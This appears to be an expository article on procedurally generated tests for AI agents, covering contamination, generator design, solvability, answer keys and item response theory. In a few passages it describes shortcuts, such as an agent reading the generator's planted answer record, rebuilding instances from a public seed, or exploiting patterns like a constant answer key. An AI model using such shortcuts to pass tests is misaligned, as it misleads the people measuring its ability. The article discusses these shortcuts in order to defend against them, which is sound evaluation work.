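# Procedurally generated test environments as a defense against memorized or looked-up solutions

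## What generated tests are and which shortcuts they are meant to block

A procedurally generated test takes its questions from a computer program instead of a fixed list. Running the program with new random numbers produces new questions of the same kind, along with the means to grade the answers. Educational testers have long built exam questions this way, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, train and test game-playing programs on generated levels. People who test language models became interested more recently, because a model trained on much of the internet may already have the test in its training data.

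Most measurement of AI systems relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems. In the simplest kind, a language model receives a question and returns an answer. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools. It can open a file, query a database or send a message, read the result, and then choose its next step. Testing an agent therefore also requires an environment for it to work in. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario. For testing, this is usually a sealed imitation of a workplace or a website, where mistakes do no real harm. For grading, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. A flight-booking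 agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the environment's database contains a reservation.

### A double booking in an office calendar

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can manage its staff's calendars. A tester gives the agent a calendar with one double booking and asks it to find and fix the conflict without changing any other appointment. A short program then checks the calendar, and the agent passes if both events are still there, neither overlaps with another event, and nothing else has moved.

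Instead of writing a hundred such calendars by hand, the tester can write a *template*, which is a task pattern with slots (educational testers call it an "item model"). A program called the *generator* then fills the slots using random numbers. In this example, it sets the names of the people and meetings, the number of events, and the kind of clash. Each finished calendar with its instruction is called an *instance*, or a level in reinforcement learning.

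Computers produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the *seed*, so the seed decides every choice the generator makes. Seed 417 might yield a calendar of twelve events in which Priya Nair has a budget review from 10:00 to 11:00 on Tuesday and a supplier call at 10:30. Seed 418 might yield forty events, with two teams in the same meeting room on Thursday afternoon. Anyone who runs the same generator with seed 417 again gets exactly the same calendar for Priya. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of scheduling assistants that negotiate with each other, uses seeds to reproduce the exact calendars, participant lists and costs of an earlier run. A tester can therefore keep the seeds private until the agent has taken the test, then publish them with the scores so that others can check the work. The set of instances that one agent receives is its *form*,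 and two agents may get the same form or different ones.

Existing benchmarks already contain the parts of this example. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with 300 calendar events and four other databases, including email and customer records. A program creates ten tasks from each of its 69 hand-written templates, which are paired with functions that compute the correct final state of the databases. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates a year of appointments without conflicts, then adds overlapping events that should be resolved according to the simulated user's priorities. Zou and colleagues instead start with a hidden solution. Their generator picks a workable slot for every meeting, then fills the calendars around those slots, so every instance is guaranteed to be solvable.

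A generated test protects against memorization when its instances are generated after the agent's training has ended, with seeds that nobody has released. Styles and colleagues published the 690 tasks that their templates produced, and a model can memorize those like any others.

### Recall, lookup and practice

An agent can do well on the calendar test without being able to manage calendars. It may recall the answer from training, look it up during the test, or have practiced on tests from the same generator.

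Recall depends on *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answer may reproduce it instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model examined could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks in a well-known set of software repairs. Fresh instances block recall because their answers did not exist when training ended. This also works for complicated objects such as neural networks. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and edit particular components inside neural networks, rebuilds the networks from fresh seeds and scrambles their internal layout while preserving what they compute. An agent therefore gains no advantage from remembering where a flaw was in an earlier release.

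This works only if the generator rarely repeats itself. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring repetition with a "collision rate", the share of questions that two independently generated versions of a test have in common, averaged over many such pairs. A generator can easily have a huge number of possible instances. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues) reports more than 10^15 for each of its 44 tasks. In a working week with forty half-hour slots, there are about 5.6 billion ways to place twelve half-hour events, and if each event takes one of fifty titles, the count passes 10^30. Nearly all of those calendars pose much the same problem, though. A huge number of instances makes it unlikely that an agent has seen a particular one before, but the agent may still have seen many like it.

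Lookup happens while the test is running. An agent with a search tool may come across the question and its answer on a web page, which is called *search-time contamination*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, estimate that it can inflate scores on public benchmarks by up to 4%. Fresh instances prevent this too, because no web page has the answer to a calendar generated a minute ago. But the agent may still find the answer in its own environment. The generator has to record where it planted the clash, and the agent can read that record if it is in a folder the agent can open. If the generator's code is public and the agent can see the seed, it can also rebuild the instance and its answer. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of what software agents remember between sessions, acknowledges this limit. Its generator draws the decisive strings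 only after the code and description are fixed, so memorizing the released material is not enough, but this gives no protection if someone accidentally places the reference solutions in the agent's environment.

Fresh instances don't stop an agent from practicing on other instances from the same generator. A developer who has the calendar generator can produce a million calendars and train an agent on them. The agent won't have seen the test calendar, but it may have learned patterns in the generator's output, such as that there is always exactly one clash, that the clash always involves the event the program added last, and that Friday afternoon is always free. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, offers evidence for this concern. In that study, training on near-copies of some benchmark questions raised scores on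 the same benchmark's other questions, but mostly not on related benchmarks.

Developers openly train models on generators, for ordinary reasons. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers a public library of more than 100 generators for both training and evaluation, and Li and colleagues use their calendar engine for both. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generation "eliminates memorization concerns" because no two instances are identical. Generation does prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, at least where instances rarely repeat, but the model can still benefit from practice on other instances from the same generator. *EMemBench* (2026), a memory test whose questions come from the agent's own play in a game, is more cautious, stating that a fixed generating procedure cannot rule out memorization of patterns or templates.

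Whether practice counts as a shortcut depends on what the tester wants to claim. Practice is useful if the tester needs an agent for calendars exactly like the generated ones, but it is a problem if the tester reads the score as evidence about real offices or about planning in general.

### Secret tests and renewed tests

A tester who worries about recall and lookup can also keep the questions secret, or keep writing new ones.

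Secrecy suits questions that no program could write, such as those in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematical problems curated by experts. Secrecy blocks recall and lookup for as long as it lasts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the FrontierMath problems may still enter training data over time because they never change. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the questions to that developer. A milder version publishes the questions and withholds only the answers. Chen and colleagues write that outsiders then cannot verify results independently or study errors in detail, and that everyone depends on a central evaluator. OpenAI favors privately written tasks but calls the approach resource-intensive.

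Renewed tests stay public and rely on their questions being newer than a model's training data. Every few months, LiveBench adds questions from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions of the past twelve months. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests. The questions are safe from recall only for models whose training ended before the questions appeared, so the protection starts to run out on the day of publication. According to Chen and colleagues, renewing the tests takes continuous human effort, contests may reuse old problems, and maintainers often overlook verification. Scores also become harder to compare over time, because agents tested in March and September answer different questions, and nobody has made sure that the two sets are equally hard.

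Most of the work in a generated test goes into building the generator. Once it works, producing another thousand instances takes almost no effort, and outsiders can inspect the code without learning the answers to the next test. However, the designer can only use questions that a program can compose and grade. An error in a template can also spoil all its instances, whereas an error in a hand-written question spoils only that question. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) built *Reasoning Core*, a collection of 50 generators for training data. When they checked their own generators and those of other collections, they found subtle mismatches between the problem as generated, its wording, the stored answer and the scoring rule.

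Generated tests share one difficulty with renewed ones. If every agent gets new questions, something has to ensure that the questions are comparable.

### What an average over random instances measures

A score on a fixed test reflects the agent's ability at that kind of task, but also the luck of which questions the author wrote and any benefit from having seen them before. Repeating the test removes neither effect because the questions stay the same. Fresh random instances remove the benefit of having seen the questions, and the effect of luck shrinks as the number of instances grows. The score then approaches the agent's average success rate over everything the generator can produce, which should make it a better measure of ability. An agent that can resolve one person's scheduling conflicts but fails when the names and times change should not get full credit for that task.

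One objection is that randomization may make some versions of a test harder than others. Imagine an agent that solves 90% of calendars with ten events and 50% of calendars with forty. On a test of fifty calendars, its expected score is 74% if thirty are short and 66% if twenty are, a difference due entirely to the random draw. The number of events is a realistic source of variation in difficulty. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) puts two or three meetings in its easy scheduling tasks and fifteen or more in its hard ones, and Li and colleagues found that one model's error rate rose steadily as the number of clashing events per decision went from two to five. Similarly, if an agent scores lower on newly generated versions of an old public test, it may have memorized the old answers, or the new versions may simply be harder. Chen and colleagues therefore want designers to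 report how much complexity varies from one version to the next.

Randomization can also change the ability a test measures, which is called the *construct* in educational testing. Forty randomly placed events may turn a test of scheduling judgment into a test of keeping one's place in a long list. This depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can run code can find any overlap with a short script, almost regardless of the number of events, while an agent without code has to compare the times one by one. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect on their generated problems. When the models had no access to tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

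## Writing the generator: what varies, what stays fixed and how answers are graded

Whoever writes a generator decides which features of a task vary randomly and which stay the same in every instance. A careless choice can give one agent harder questions than another, or make the test measure something other than what was intended. Educational testers faced this problem decades before there were language models to test, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

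### From item forms to item models

Hively, Patterson and Page (1968), in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*, started from the complete set of questions that a test could contain, rather than whatever questions its author happened to think of. They described this set with rules called "item forms". One form might allow any subtraction of two-digit numbers that requires borrowing. The questions on a test are a sample from this set, which anyone can inspect, and a pupil's score estimates how much of the set the pupil can handle.

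Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, trace their item models to this work. According to them, the early researchers knew that they had to control difficulty but lacked the theories of thinking that would have explained it. An item model records which parts of a question could have been different, which a question writer normally only keeps in mind. Bejar and colleagues worked with questions for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, and later tried their models on test-takers. They turned 147 of the 408 questions in a practice pool into models, skipping any that would have produced only a few instances. Experienced staff then wrote sample instances by hand, and the team dropped models whose instances were too alike or seemed to differ noticeably in difficulty.

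### Features that change difficulty and features that should not

A *radical* is a feature that changes how hard a question is, and an *incidental* is a surface feature that should not change the difficulty. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) illustrates both with a problem for eleven-year-olds. Ann has paid $1,525 for a square lawn at $45 per square metre, and the pupil must find the length of its side. The pupil divides to get the area, then takes the square root to get 5.8 metres. The payment and the price are incidentals, and changing only those gives *isomorphic* instances, which test the same content at the same difficulty. If the lawn may also be circular, the pupil needs a different formula, so shape is a radical.

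The numbers can vary without affecting the item's difficulty only within limits. In this item model the payment can be $1,525, $1,600 or $1,675 and the price $30 or $40, and none of the six possible square lawns has sides that are a whole number of metres long. If the designers had also allowed a price of $25, a payment of $1,600 would cover exactly 64 square metres, and many pupils could work out the 8-metre side in their heads.

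An author with a *strong theory* can predict difficulty from a psychological account of the task. In mental rotation tests, people judge whether two drawings show the same object turned around. They take longer the further the object has turned, so the angle is an obvious radical, and in 1990 Bejar used research on rotation to generate such questions. Gierl and colleagues note that few theories this good exist. An author without one uses *weak theory*, which means taking a question whose difficulty is known from earlier exams, changing only what experience suggests is harmless, and assuming that the new questions are as hard as the original. This works for almost any subject, but the author can't predict or easily control the new questions' difficulty.

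Designers of agent tests usually have even less information. They may know how hard the original task was for people or for an older model, but they cannot infer from that which changes will matter to the agent they are about to test.

### A map question with at most 24 versions

One of Bejar and colleagues' item models is based on a question that gives a map scale of 1 centimeter to 30 kilometers and asks which of two quantities is greater. Column A is the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometers apart, and column B is 60 centimeters. The test-taker can also answer that the two are equal or that there is not enough information. Since 2,000 divided by 30 is about 66.7, column A is greater.

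The model replaces parts of this question with slots. The map unit is an inch or a centimeter, and the unit in column B is simply its plural. The unit on the ground is miles or kilometers. The scale is 30, 60 or 90, and the real distance is 2,000 or 4,000. The program doesn't draw the number in column B at random but calculates it, dividing the distance by the scale and rounding down to a multiple of ten. Leaving the units aside, there are six versions:

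| Scale | Real distance | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 66.7 | 60 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 133.3 | 130 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 33.3 | 30 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 66.7 | 60 |
| 90 | 2,000 | 22.2 | 20 |
| 90 | 4,000 | 44.4 | 40 |

With two map units and two ground units, there are at most 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 instances. The four examples that Bejar and colleagues print all pair inches with miles and centimeters with kilometers. If the program always does so, there are only 12 instances.

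Column A is greater in every row, so the model stores a single answer key, A. The key is correct only because the designers chose their ranges well. With a scale of 40 and a distance of 2,000, both columns would contain 50 and the stored key would be wrong. The constant key hardly matters to a GRE candidate who sees one such question. An agent that has trained on the template, however, can choose A whenever a question mentions a map drawn to scale, without memorizing 24 answers. A designer could prevent this by sometimes rounding up instead of down, which would make column B greater.

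### How soon instances repeat

Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, explain that the maximum number of instances a template can produce is the product of the number of values in each slot. The usable number can be much smaller. Their example is a medical exam question about a patient with a hernia, with slots for eight ages, two genders and four values each of pain, location, onset, physical findings and blood results. These give 16,384 combinations, but many describe patients who could not exist. After applying constraints on which symptoms occur together, Gierl and Lai's program generated 256 questions. That is the number to expect if each of four kinds of hernia fixes everything except age, gender and location. Varying the wording and order of the sentences raised the total to 16,384 again but added no new medical problems.

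The well-known birthday calculation shows how soon such a generator repeats itself. Suppose that *N* instances are equally likely and a tester draws *n* of them. The second draw differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/*N*, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/*N*, and so on. Multiplying these together gives the chance of no repeat, so

P(at least one repeat) = 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)(1 − 2/*N*) … (1 − (*n* − 1)/*N*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*(*n* − 1)/2*N*).

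The chance of a repeat reaches one half when the number of draws, *n*, is about 1.18 times the square root of the number of possible instances, *N*. For the 24 map questions, the chance is 49% after six draws and 89% after ten. Passing one half takes 20 draws with 256 instances, 151 with 16,384, and about 37 million with 10^15, the minimum that BeyondBench reports for each of its tasks.

A match between the test and the agent's training data is more serious than a repeat within one form, which only wastes a question, and its probability follows a different formula. If the agent has seen *m* random instances from a generator with *N* possible instances, the chance that a new one is among them is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*m*. The chance is 98.6% after a hundred map questions, but about one in a billion after a million instances from a generator with 10^15 possible instances.

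Repeats can be more common than these figures suggest if some instances are more likely than others, because the likely ones come up again sooner. The seed also limits how many different instances a program can produce. Many programs use a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. With a seed of that size, a calendar generator with 10^30 possible calendars can produce at most 4.3 billion of them, and the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 77,000 draws.

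### The same design in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own mathematics for a family of related tasks. The basic model, a Markov decision process, consists of the states an environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a hidden parameter, the *context*, which affects the rewards and how the environment responds. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device.

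Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader version in which the context can also set the starting state and what the agent observes. The agent may or may not be able to see the context itself. It can change between episodes but never during one, just as a seed stays the same throughout an instance. If *M* is the whole family of tasks, *M_c* the single task with context *c*, and *p*(*c*) the probability of drawing that context, then the expected return of an agent's strategy π is

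R(π, *M*) = E_{*c* ~ *p*(*c*)} [R(π, *M_c*)].

A score on random instances estimates this average. The average depends on both the agent and *p*(*c*), which the generator's author chooses.

In the calendar test, the state is the contents of the calendar database, the actions are the agent's tool calls, and the reward is the checker's verdict. A seed can change the starting state by choosing which events are in the calendar. It can change the observations, for example by making the calendar tool return twenty events at a time instead of all of them. It can change the dynamics, for example by making room bookings in some offices take effect only after someone approves them. It can also change the reward by deciding which of two clashing meetings the user wants to keep. The agent then needs a way to learn this preference, because otherwise no single strategy could succeed on every instance.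 Kirk and colleagues found that designers favor what is easiest to program. Of the 55 environments they reviewed, 76% varied the state and 53% the observations, but only 36% varied the reward and 35% the dynamics.

Kirk and colleagues also criticize generators that let the tester control only the seed. The seed determines every feature at once, so the tester can't check whether an agent copes with more events while everything else stays the same. *Procgen*, a set of generated arcade games, has this problem. It has an easy and a hard setting, but *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the games, explains that these describe the whole distribution of levels and that individual levels within each setting vary widely in difficulty. They recommend combining random generation with features that the researcher controls directly. In a test,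 the tester would naturally set the radicals and leave the incidentals to the seed.

### Sorting the variables of the calendar test

That division requires a decision about each variable in the template. A first attempt for the calendar test might look like this:

| Variable | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names and meeting titles | Incidental | A clash depends on times, people and rooms, whatever their names |
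| Day of the clash | Incidental | The same comparison works on any weekday |
| Number of events | Radical for an agent without code | Twelve events form 66 pairs to compare, and forty form 780 |
| Kind of clash | Radical | A shared room requires comparing the calendars of different people |
| Free slots nearby | Radical | With fewer gaps, fewer repairs are acceptable |
| Events returned per tool call | Radical | An agent may stop after the first page |
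| Which meeting may move | Radical | The agent may have to look up the user's priorities |

Even the safest incidentals need limits. If two employees are both named Priya, the agent first has to work out which one the instruction means. When names for nine employees are drawn at random from a list of fifty, the chance that at least two share a name is 53%. The generator should therefore draw names without replacement, unless the tester wants ambiguity and controls it as a radical.

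The way an agent receives a problem can affect difficulty more than the problem itself. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same planning problems in two forms. One form put all the information in the text, while the other required the model to gather it through tools as its own actions changed the situation. Models did well on the written problems and much worse on the interactive ones. A generator that sometimes states a fact in the instruction and sometimes hides it in a database therefore varies a strong radical.

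*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) uses a language model to build complete office environments, and lets the tester adjust how much the request leaves unsaid, how many steps the task needs and which misleading records the environment contains. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether the "APAC vendors" are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that the manager is asking about the share of metals suppliers' deliveries that arrived on time, that the relevant standard is 90%, not the 85% that applies to a different measure, and that the 96 relevant deliveries don't fit on one page of 50 rows.

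Changing these settings affected difficulty. Noronha and colleagues count a task as hard if the average score over eight attempts is below 0.30, and as easy if it is at least 0.80. Moving from the low to the harder configuration raised the share of hard tasks from 10% to 39% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 33% to 70% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b. Claude's share of easy tasks fell only from 55% to 51%, so most of the increase in hard tasks came from the middle range, and the harder configuration still gave Claude a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

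### Making sure that every instance has a solution

A generated instance may be impossible, and a model's failure to solve it then looks like a lack of ability. This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models solved none of the puzzles with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that those puzzles were impossible because the boat had only three seats. Two seats are enough for at most three pairs, three seats for at most five, and four seats for any number.

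Adding a seat to the boat would have made the larger puzzles solvable. In a later reply, *The Illusion of Thinking* instead restricted its analysis to fewer than six pairs, because a four-seat boat changes the task and makes it less suitable for testing planning. The number of pairs and the number of seats are both radicals, and whether a puzzle can be solved depends on both. A newer puzzle generator, in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), varies the boat's capacity with these limits in mind.

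Random generation without any such knowledge can fail almost every time. *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search* (2022) compared methods for making game levels and found that only 0.2% of purely random mazes and 8% of random Mario levels had a solution. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of their levels are solvable but don't guarantee it. If one level in a hundred were impossible, a test of fifty levels would contain at least one impossible level about 39% of the time, and even a perfect agent would then lose at least two percentage points.

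The simplest remedy is to run a solver on each instance and discard those without a solution, but this can shift the mix of tasks. If crowded calendars are more often impossible, the remaining calendars will be emptier than the tester intended. Noronha and colleagues' results are consistent with such a shift. Of 350 candidate tasks in each configuration, they kept 297 in the easier one and 280 in the harder one after repairs. A tester should therefore check the distribution of radicals again after discarding instances.

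Another approach is to fix the solution first and build the environment around it, as the CalBench generator does with its hidden meeting slots. Shen and colleagues start from a mathematical model, such as a shop that has to decide how much stock to order each week. A conventional solver computes the best possible profit before a language model turns the problem into a simulated business with tools. If *u* is the profit that the agent achieves, *u*₀ the profit of a simple default strategy and *u*\* the best possible profit, the score is

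*r* = (*u* − *u*₀) / (*u*\* − *u*₀),

cut off at 0 and 1. This puts instances with large and small profits on the same scale. It does not make them equally hard, because the solver knows the future demand that the agent has to guess. A score of 1 may be within reach on one instance and out of reach on another.

With any generator, the tester can replay a reference solution before using an instance. A script performs the correct actions, and the grader should award a pass. Shen and colleagues run each environment before admitting it and, where they have a suitable script, also check that a replay gives the value the solver computed. The script should use the same tools and permissions as the agent. Otherwise it may succeed with information the agent can't get, which would violate what Noronha and colleagues call the "answerability invariant", which requires the task and the accessible environment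 together to contain everything the agent needs.

A successful replay proves that one route exists and that the grader accepts it. The tester can also replay wrong solutions to check that the grader rejects them. In the calendar test, one script might do nothing, another might delete one of the clashing meetings, and a third might move the supplier call on top of a different event.

### Making sure that the answer key is right

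A solvable instance can still have more than one reasonable answer. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, found this fault in a template for a school mathematics problem that asks how much more likely someone is to roll a number greater than 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. With an ordinary die, the probabilities are one half and one quarter, so a reader could answer either 200 percent, because the first is twice as likely, or 25 percentage points. The team fixed the question by asking for percentage points.

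Enevoldsen and colleagues translated their 100 templates into 15 languages and drew 20 instances from each, so this one fault could have reached 300 questions. They therefore checked the English templates first. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 twenty instances of each problem and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake, reading its reasoning to see what had gone wrong. This finds unclear questions efficiently, but it misses any fault that the model shares with the answer key. Reviewing a random sample of the templates the model answered correctly would help catch those.

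The team also wrote automatic tests, one of which fills each template with its original values and checks that the result matches the original question. The item model for Ann's lawn would fail that test because the original price was $45 and the price slot allows only $30 or $40.

When the answer is a single value, it is safest to compute the answer key from the finished instance. In AutoGym, a language model proposes the records and the solution path, and a program then follows that path through the database to compute the answer. For the purchasing manager, the program found 78 on-time deliveries out of 96, or 81.25%. Another check looks for a second answer that would be equally defensible. A key computed by the generator's own code will still repeat any mistake in that code. A separate program that solves a sample of small instances by a different method can reveal such mistakes, even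 if that method is a slow one that tries every possibility.

Many agent tasks have more than one correct answer. Priya's double booking has dozens of good solutions, since either meeting can move and several slots may be free. The grader can examine the final state of the environment, as WorkBench does, and accept any calendar that meets the stated conditions. This is fair to an agent that finds an unusual route, but the conditions must cover everything that matters. In the calendar test described so far, an agent could move the supplier call to three o'clock on Sunday morning and pass. A rule about working hours would prevent this, but some weeks may then have no free slot, so the tester has to check solvability again. A final-state check also misses side effects that the database doesn't record, such as a confusing email to the supplier.

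Rules about the agent's method can catch some of what a check of the final state misses, but they may also penalize correct work. One criterion in Noronha and colleagues' example requires the agent to apply its three filters at the same time, even though applying them one after another gives the same 96 deliveries.

### Grading criteria that the generator fills in

Some tasks need more detailed grading than a check of one value or state. In *PARAMETR-Bench*, a test of scientific data analysis, agents work through several steps, such as reading spectra, estimating the distances of galaxies and calculating how fast the universe expands. The generator takes a seed and a difficulty level and produces images and tables for the agent and the true values for the grader.

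The grading criteria start as templates, which the author calls "metarubrics". One is for checking whether the agent found the correct redshift, a measure of how far a galaxy's light has shifted toward red. It has blanks for the galaxy's name, the value and the permitted range, which the generator fills in from the true values. For galaxy GID075008, the true value is 0.02978 and the permitted range is 0.02928 to 0.03028. A second language model then compares the agent's report with each completed criterion and marks it passed or failed. The questions and criteria can't become inconsistent with each other, because both come from the same numbers. However, the author acknowledges that any error in the generator passes into every criterion derived from it.

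The generator also varies some facts that a model may know from physics books. It draws the expansion rate of the universe from a distribution centered away from the measured value, so an agent that reports the textbook figure instead of analyzing the data will usually be wrong. But varying the data did not always force agents to use the intended skill. In one particle physics instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image showing the detector's layout. It worked out the layout from the measurements instead, which a simplification in the task made legitimate, so the final result did not show whether the model could read the image.

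The difficulty levels did not work as planned either. The author defined easy, medium and hard settings by changing the amount of data, the noise and other features that would make the task harder for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored lowest on the hard setting, but they did worse on easy than on medium. The author suggests that what makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for language models, or that the result is due to chance, since the comparison used only two seeds.

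A third suggested explanation is the scoring. Each metarubric carries the same total weight at every level, so one mistake loses a third of that weight with three galaxies and a thirtieth with thirty. This makes scores on small datasets vary more, but it lowers their average only if the agent makes a similar number of mistakes however much data it has. If the chance of a mistake on each galaxy is the same at every level, so is the expected score. Two seeds per setting are too few to tell these explanations apart.

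## Measuring whether versions are equally hard: methods and results from human testing

Only test-takers' results can show whether a designer has sorted variables correctly into radicals and incidentals. Educational testers have tried their item models on thousands of people. Some item models produced instances of nearly equal difficulty, but others produced instances that varied widely. Testers often describe difficulty using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a particular question correctly.

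### The three-parameter curve

The share of people who answer a question correctly depends on who took the test. A question that 80% of engineering students get right may defeat most twelve-year-olds. Item response theory deals with this by placing people and questions on the same scale, usually one on which a reference group has an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a person with ability θ, the three-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as

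P(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. The *difficulty*, *b*, sets its position. A person of ability *b* has a chance of success halfway between *c* and 1. The *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how sharply the question separates people just below *b* from people just above it. (Some textbooks multiply *a* by 1.7, which only changes its unit.) The *guessing* parameter, *c*, is the lowest point of the curve. *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (de Ayala, 2022) gives the example of people who know little mathematics answering a question on topology. They will usually get it wrong, but if the question offers four options, about a quarter may still pick the right one.

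The GRE map question also has four options, so *c* might be 0.25. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0, a person's chance of answering correctly is 39% at ability −1, 63% at ability 0, and 86% at ability 1. In the calendar test, *c* is close to zero because random edits almost never repair a double booking.

Testers *calibrate* a question by estimating its three parameters from many people's answers. They can then estimate a new person's ability by finding the value of θ that best fits that person's right and wrong answers. Templates could greatly reduce the work of calibration. A tester could calibrate each template once and give the same three values to all its instances, including those not yet generated, but only if the instances are equally hard.

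### How unequal instances flatten the curve

Suppose a calendar template produces easy instances with difficulty −1 and hard ones with difficulty 1, equally often. Both kinds have discrimination 1.5 and no guessing. The table gives the chance of success on each kind, the average of the two, and the chance of success on an instance with difficulty 0.

| Ability | Easy instance | Hard instance | Average of the two | Instance of difficulty 0 |
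|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 18% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| −1 | 50% | 5% | 27% | 18% |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

A tester who knows only which template an instance came from must use the average of the instances' curves, the *expected response function*, which is flatter than the curve for a single instance. Moving from an ability of −1 to 1 raises the chance of success by 64 percentage points on the instance of difficulty 0, but by only 45 points on average across the easy and hard instances. A correct answer is weaker evidence of ability because the person may have received an easy instance.

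The information that one answer gives about ability is the square of the curve's slope divided by P(1 − P). For a person with ability 0, this is 0.56 on the instance of difficulty 0 and 0.20 on the mixture, so a test using the mixture would need about 2.8 times as many questions to measure this person equally precisely.

### The GRE simulation

Bejar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal instances by simulating a GRE. Their pool contained the 147 item models and 261 ordinary questions. Each simulated person took a 28-question adaptive test, in which a program chose each question to suit its current estimate of the person's ability. Whenever the program chose an item model, it drew "true" difficulty, discrimination and guessing values for that instance from a distribution centered on the original question's values. It used these values to set the chance of a correct answer, but scored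 the answer with the item model's flattened curve, since a real tester wouldn't know the true values.

Bejar and colleagues had no data on how much the instances of a template differ, so they substituted the variation between repeated estimates for the same unchanged question, using GRE questions that testers had calibrated several times. They picked a best, a medium and a worst case, in which the standard deviation of difficulty was about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.58.

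The ability estimates were not too high or too low on average in any of these cases. In the best case, precision was close to what identical instances gave. Precision fell by similar amounts in the medium and worst cases, mainly in the middle of the score range. Bejar and colleagues suggest that the medium level of variation may already do as much harm as the worst. The standard deviations for those two cases are also close to each other.

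They consider the loss manageable because a longer test can make up for it. If a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing, and its instances vary in difficulty as much as in the worst case, the middle of the curve becomes roughly 14% less steep. The test then needs about 36% more such questions to measure a person at that level equally well. A careless template could cause a larger loss, because even the worst case came from repeated calibrations of identical questions.

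### The GRE field study

Bejar and colleagues then gave a real adaptive test to paid volunteers who were college seniors or first-year graduate students and had already taken the GRE, and got usable results from 243 of them. Each person answered 28 questions, of which between 14 and 21 were generated during the test. The scores correlated at .87 with the volunteers' earlier GRE scores, as high as the correlation between two attempts at the ordinary GRE. Replacing half or more of the questions with generated ones did not noticeably change how the test ranked people.

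However, the average score fell from 718 to 693. A correlation can't reveal such a drop, because it would stay the same if everyone lost 25 points. Bejar and colleagues attribute the drop to lower motivation and to regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high scores to score closer to average the next time. The average for all GRE test-takers was 565. If the researchers had selected people purely for their high scores, a correlation of .87 would predict an average of about 698 on the second test, which would account for most of the drop. But they recruited volunteers, and students who are simply good at mathematics wouldn't be expected to regress that far. The generated instances may also have been slightly harder than the originals. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that took ordinary questions under the same conditions.

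A second part of the study compared instances directly. After the adaptive test, each volunteer took one of three 30-question forms, assigned at random. Each form contained different instances of the same 20 item models, in the same order. The difficulties of matching instances correlated at .80 to .88 across forms, and people spent similar amounts of time on them.

Bejar and colleagues read this as a high level of equivalence, but the correlation also depends on how much the templates differ from one another. If the templates' average difficulties have a standard deviation of *s*, and instances vary around their template's average with a standard deviation of *w*, the expected correlation between forms is

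*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + *w*²).

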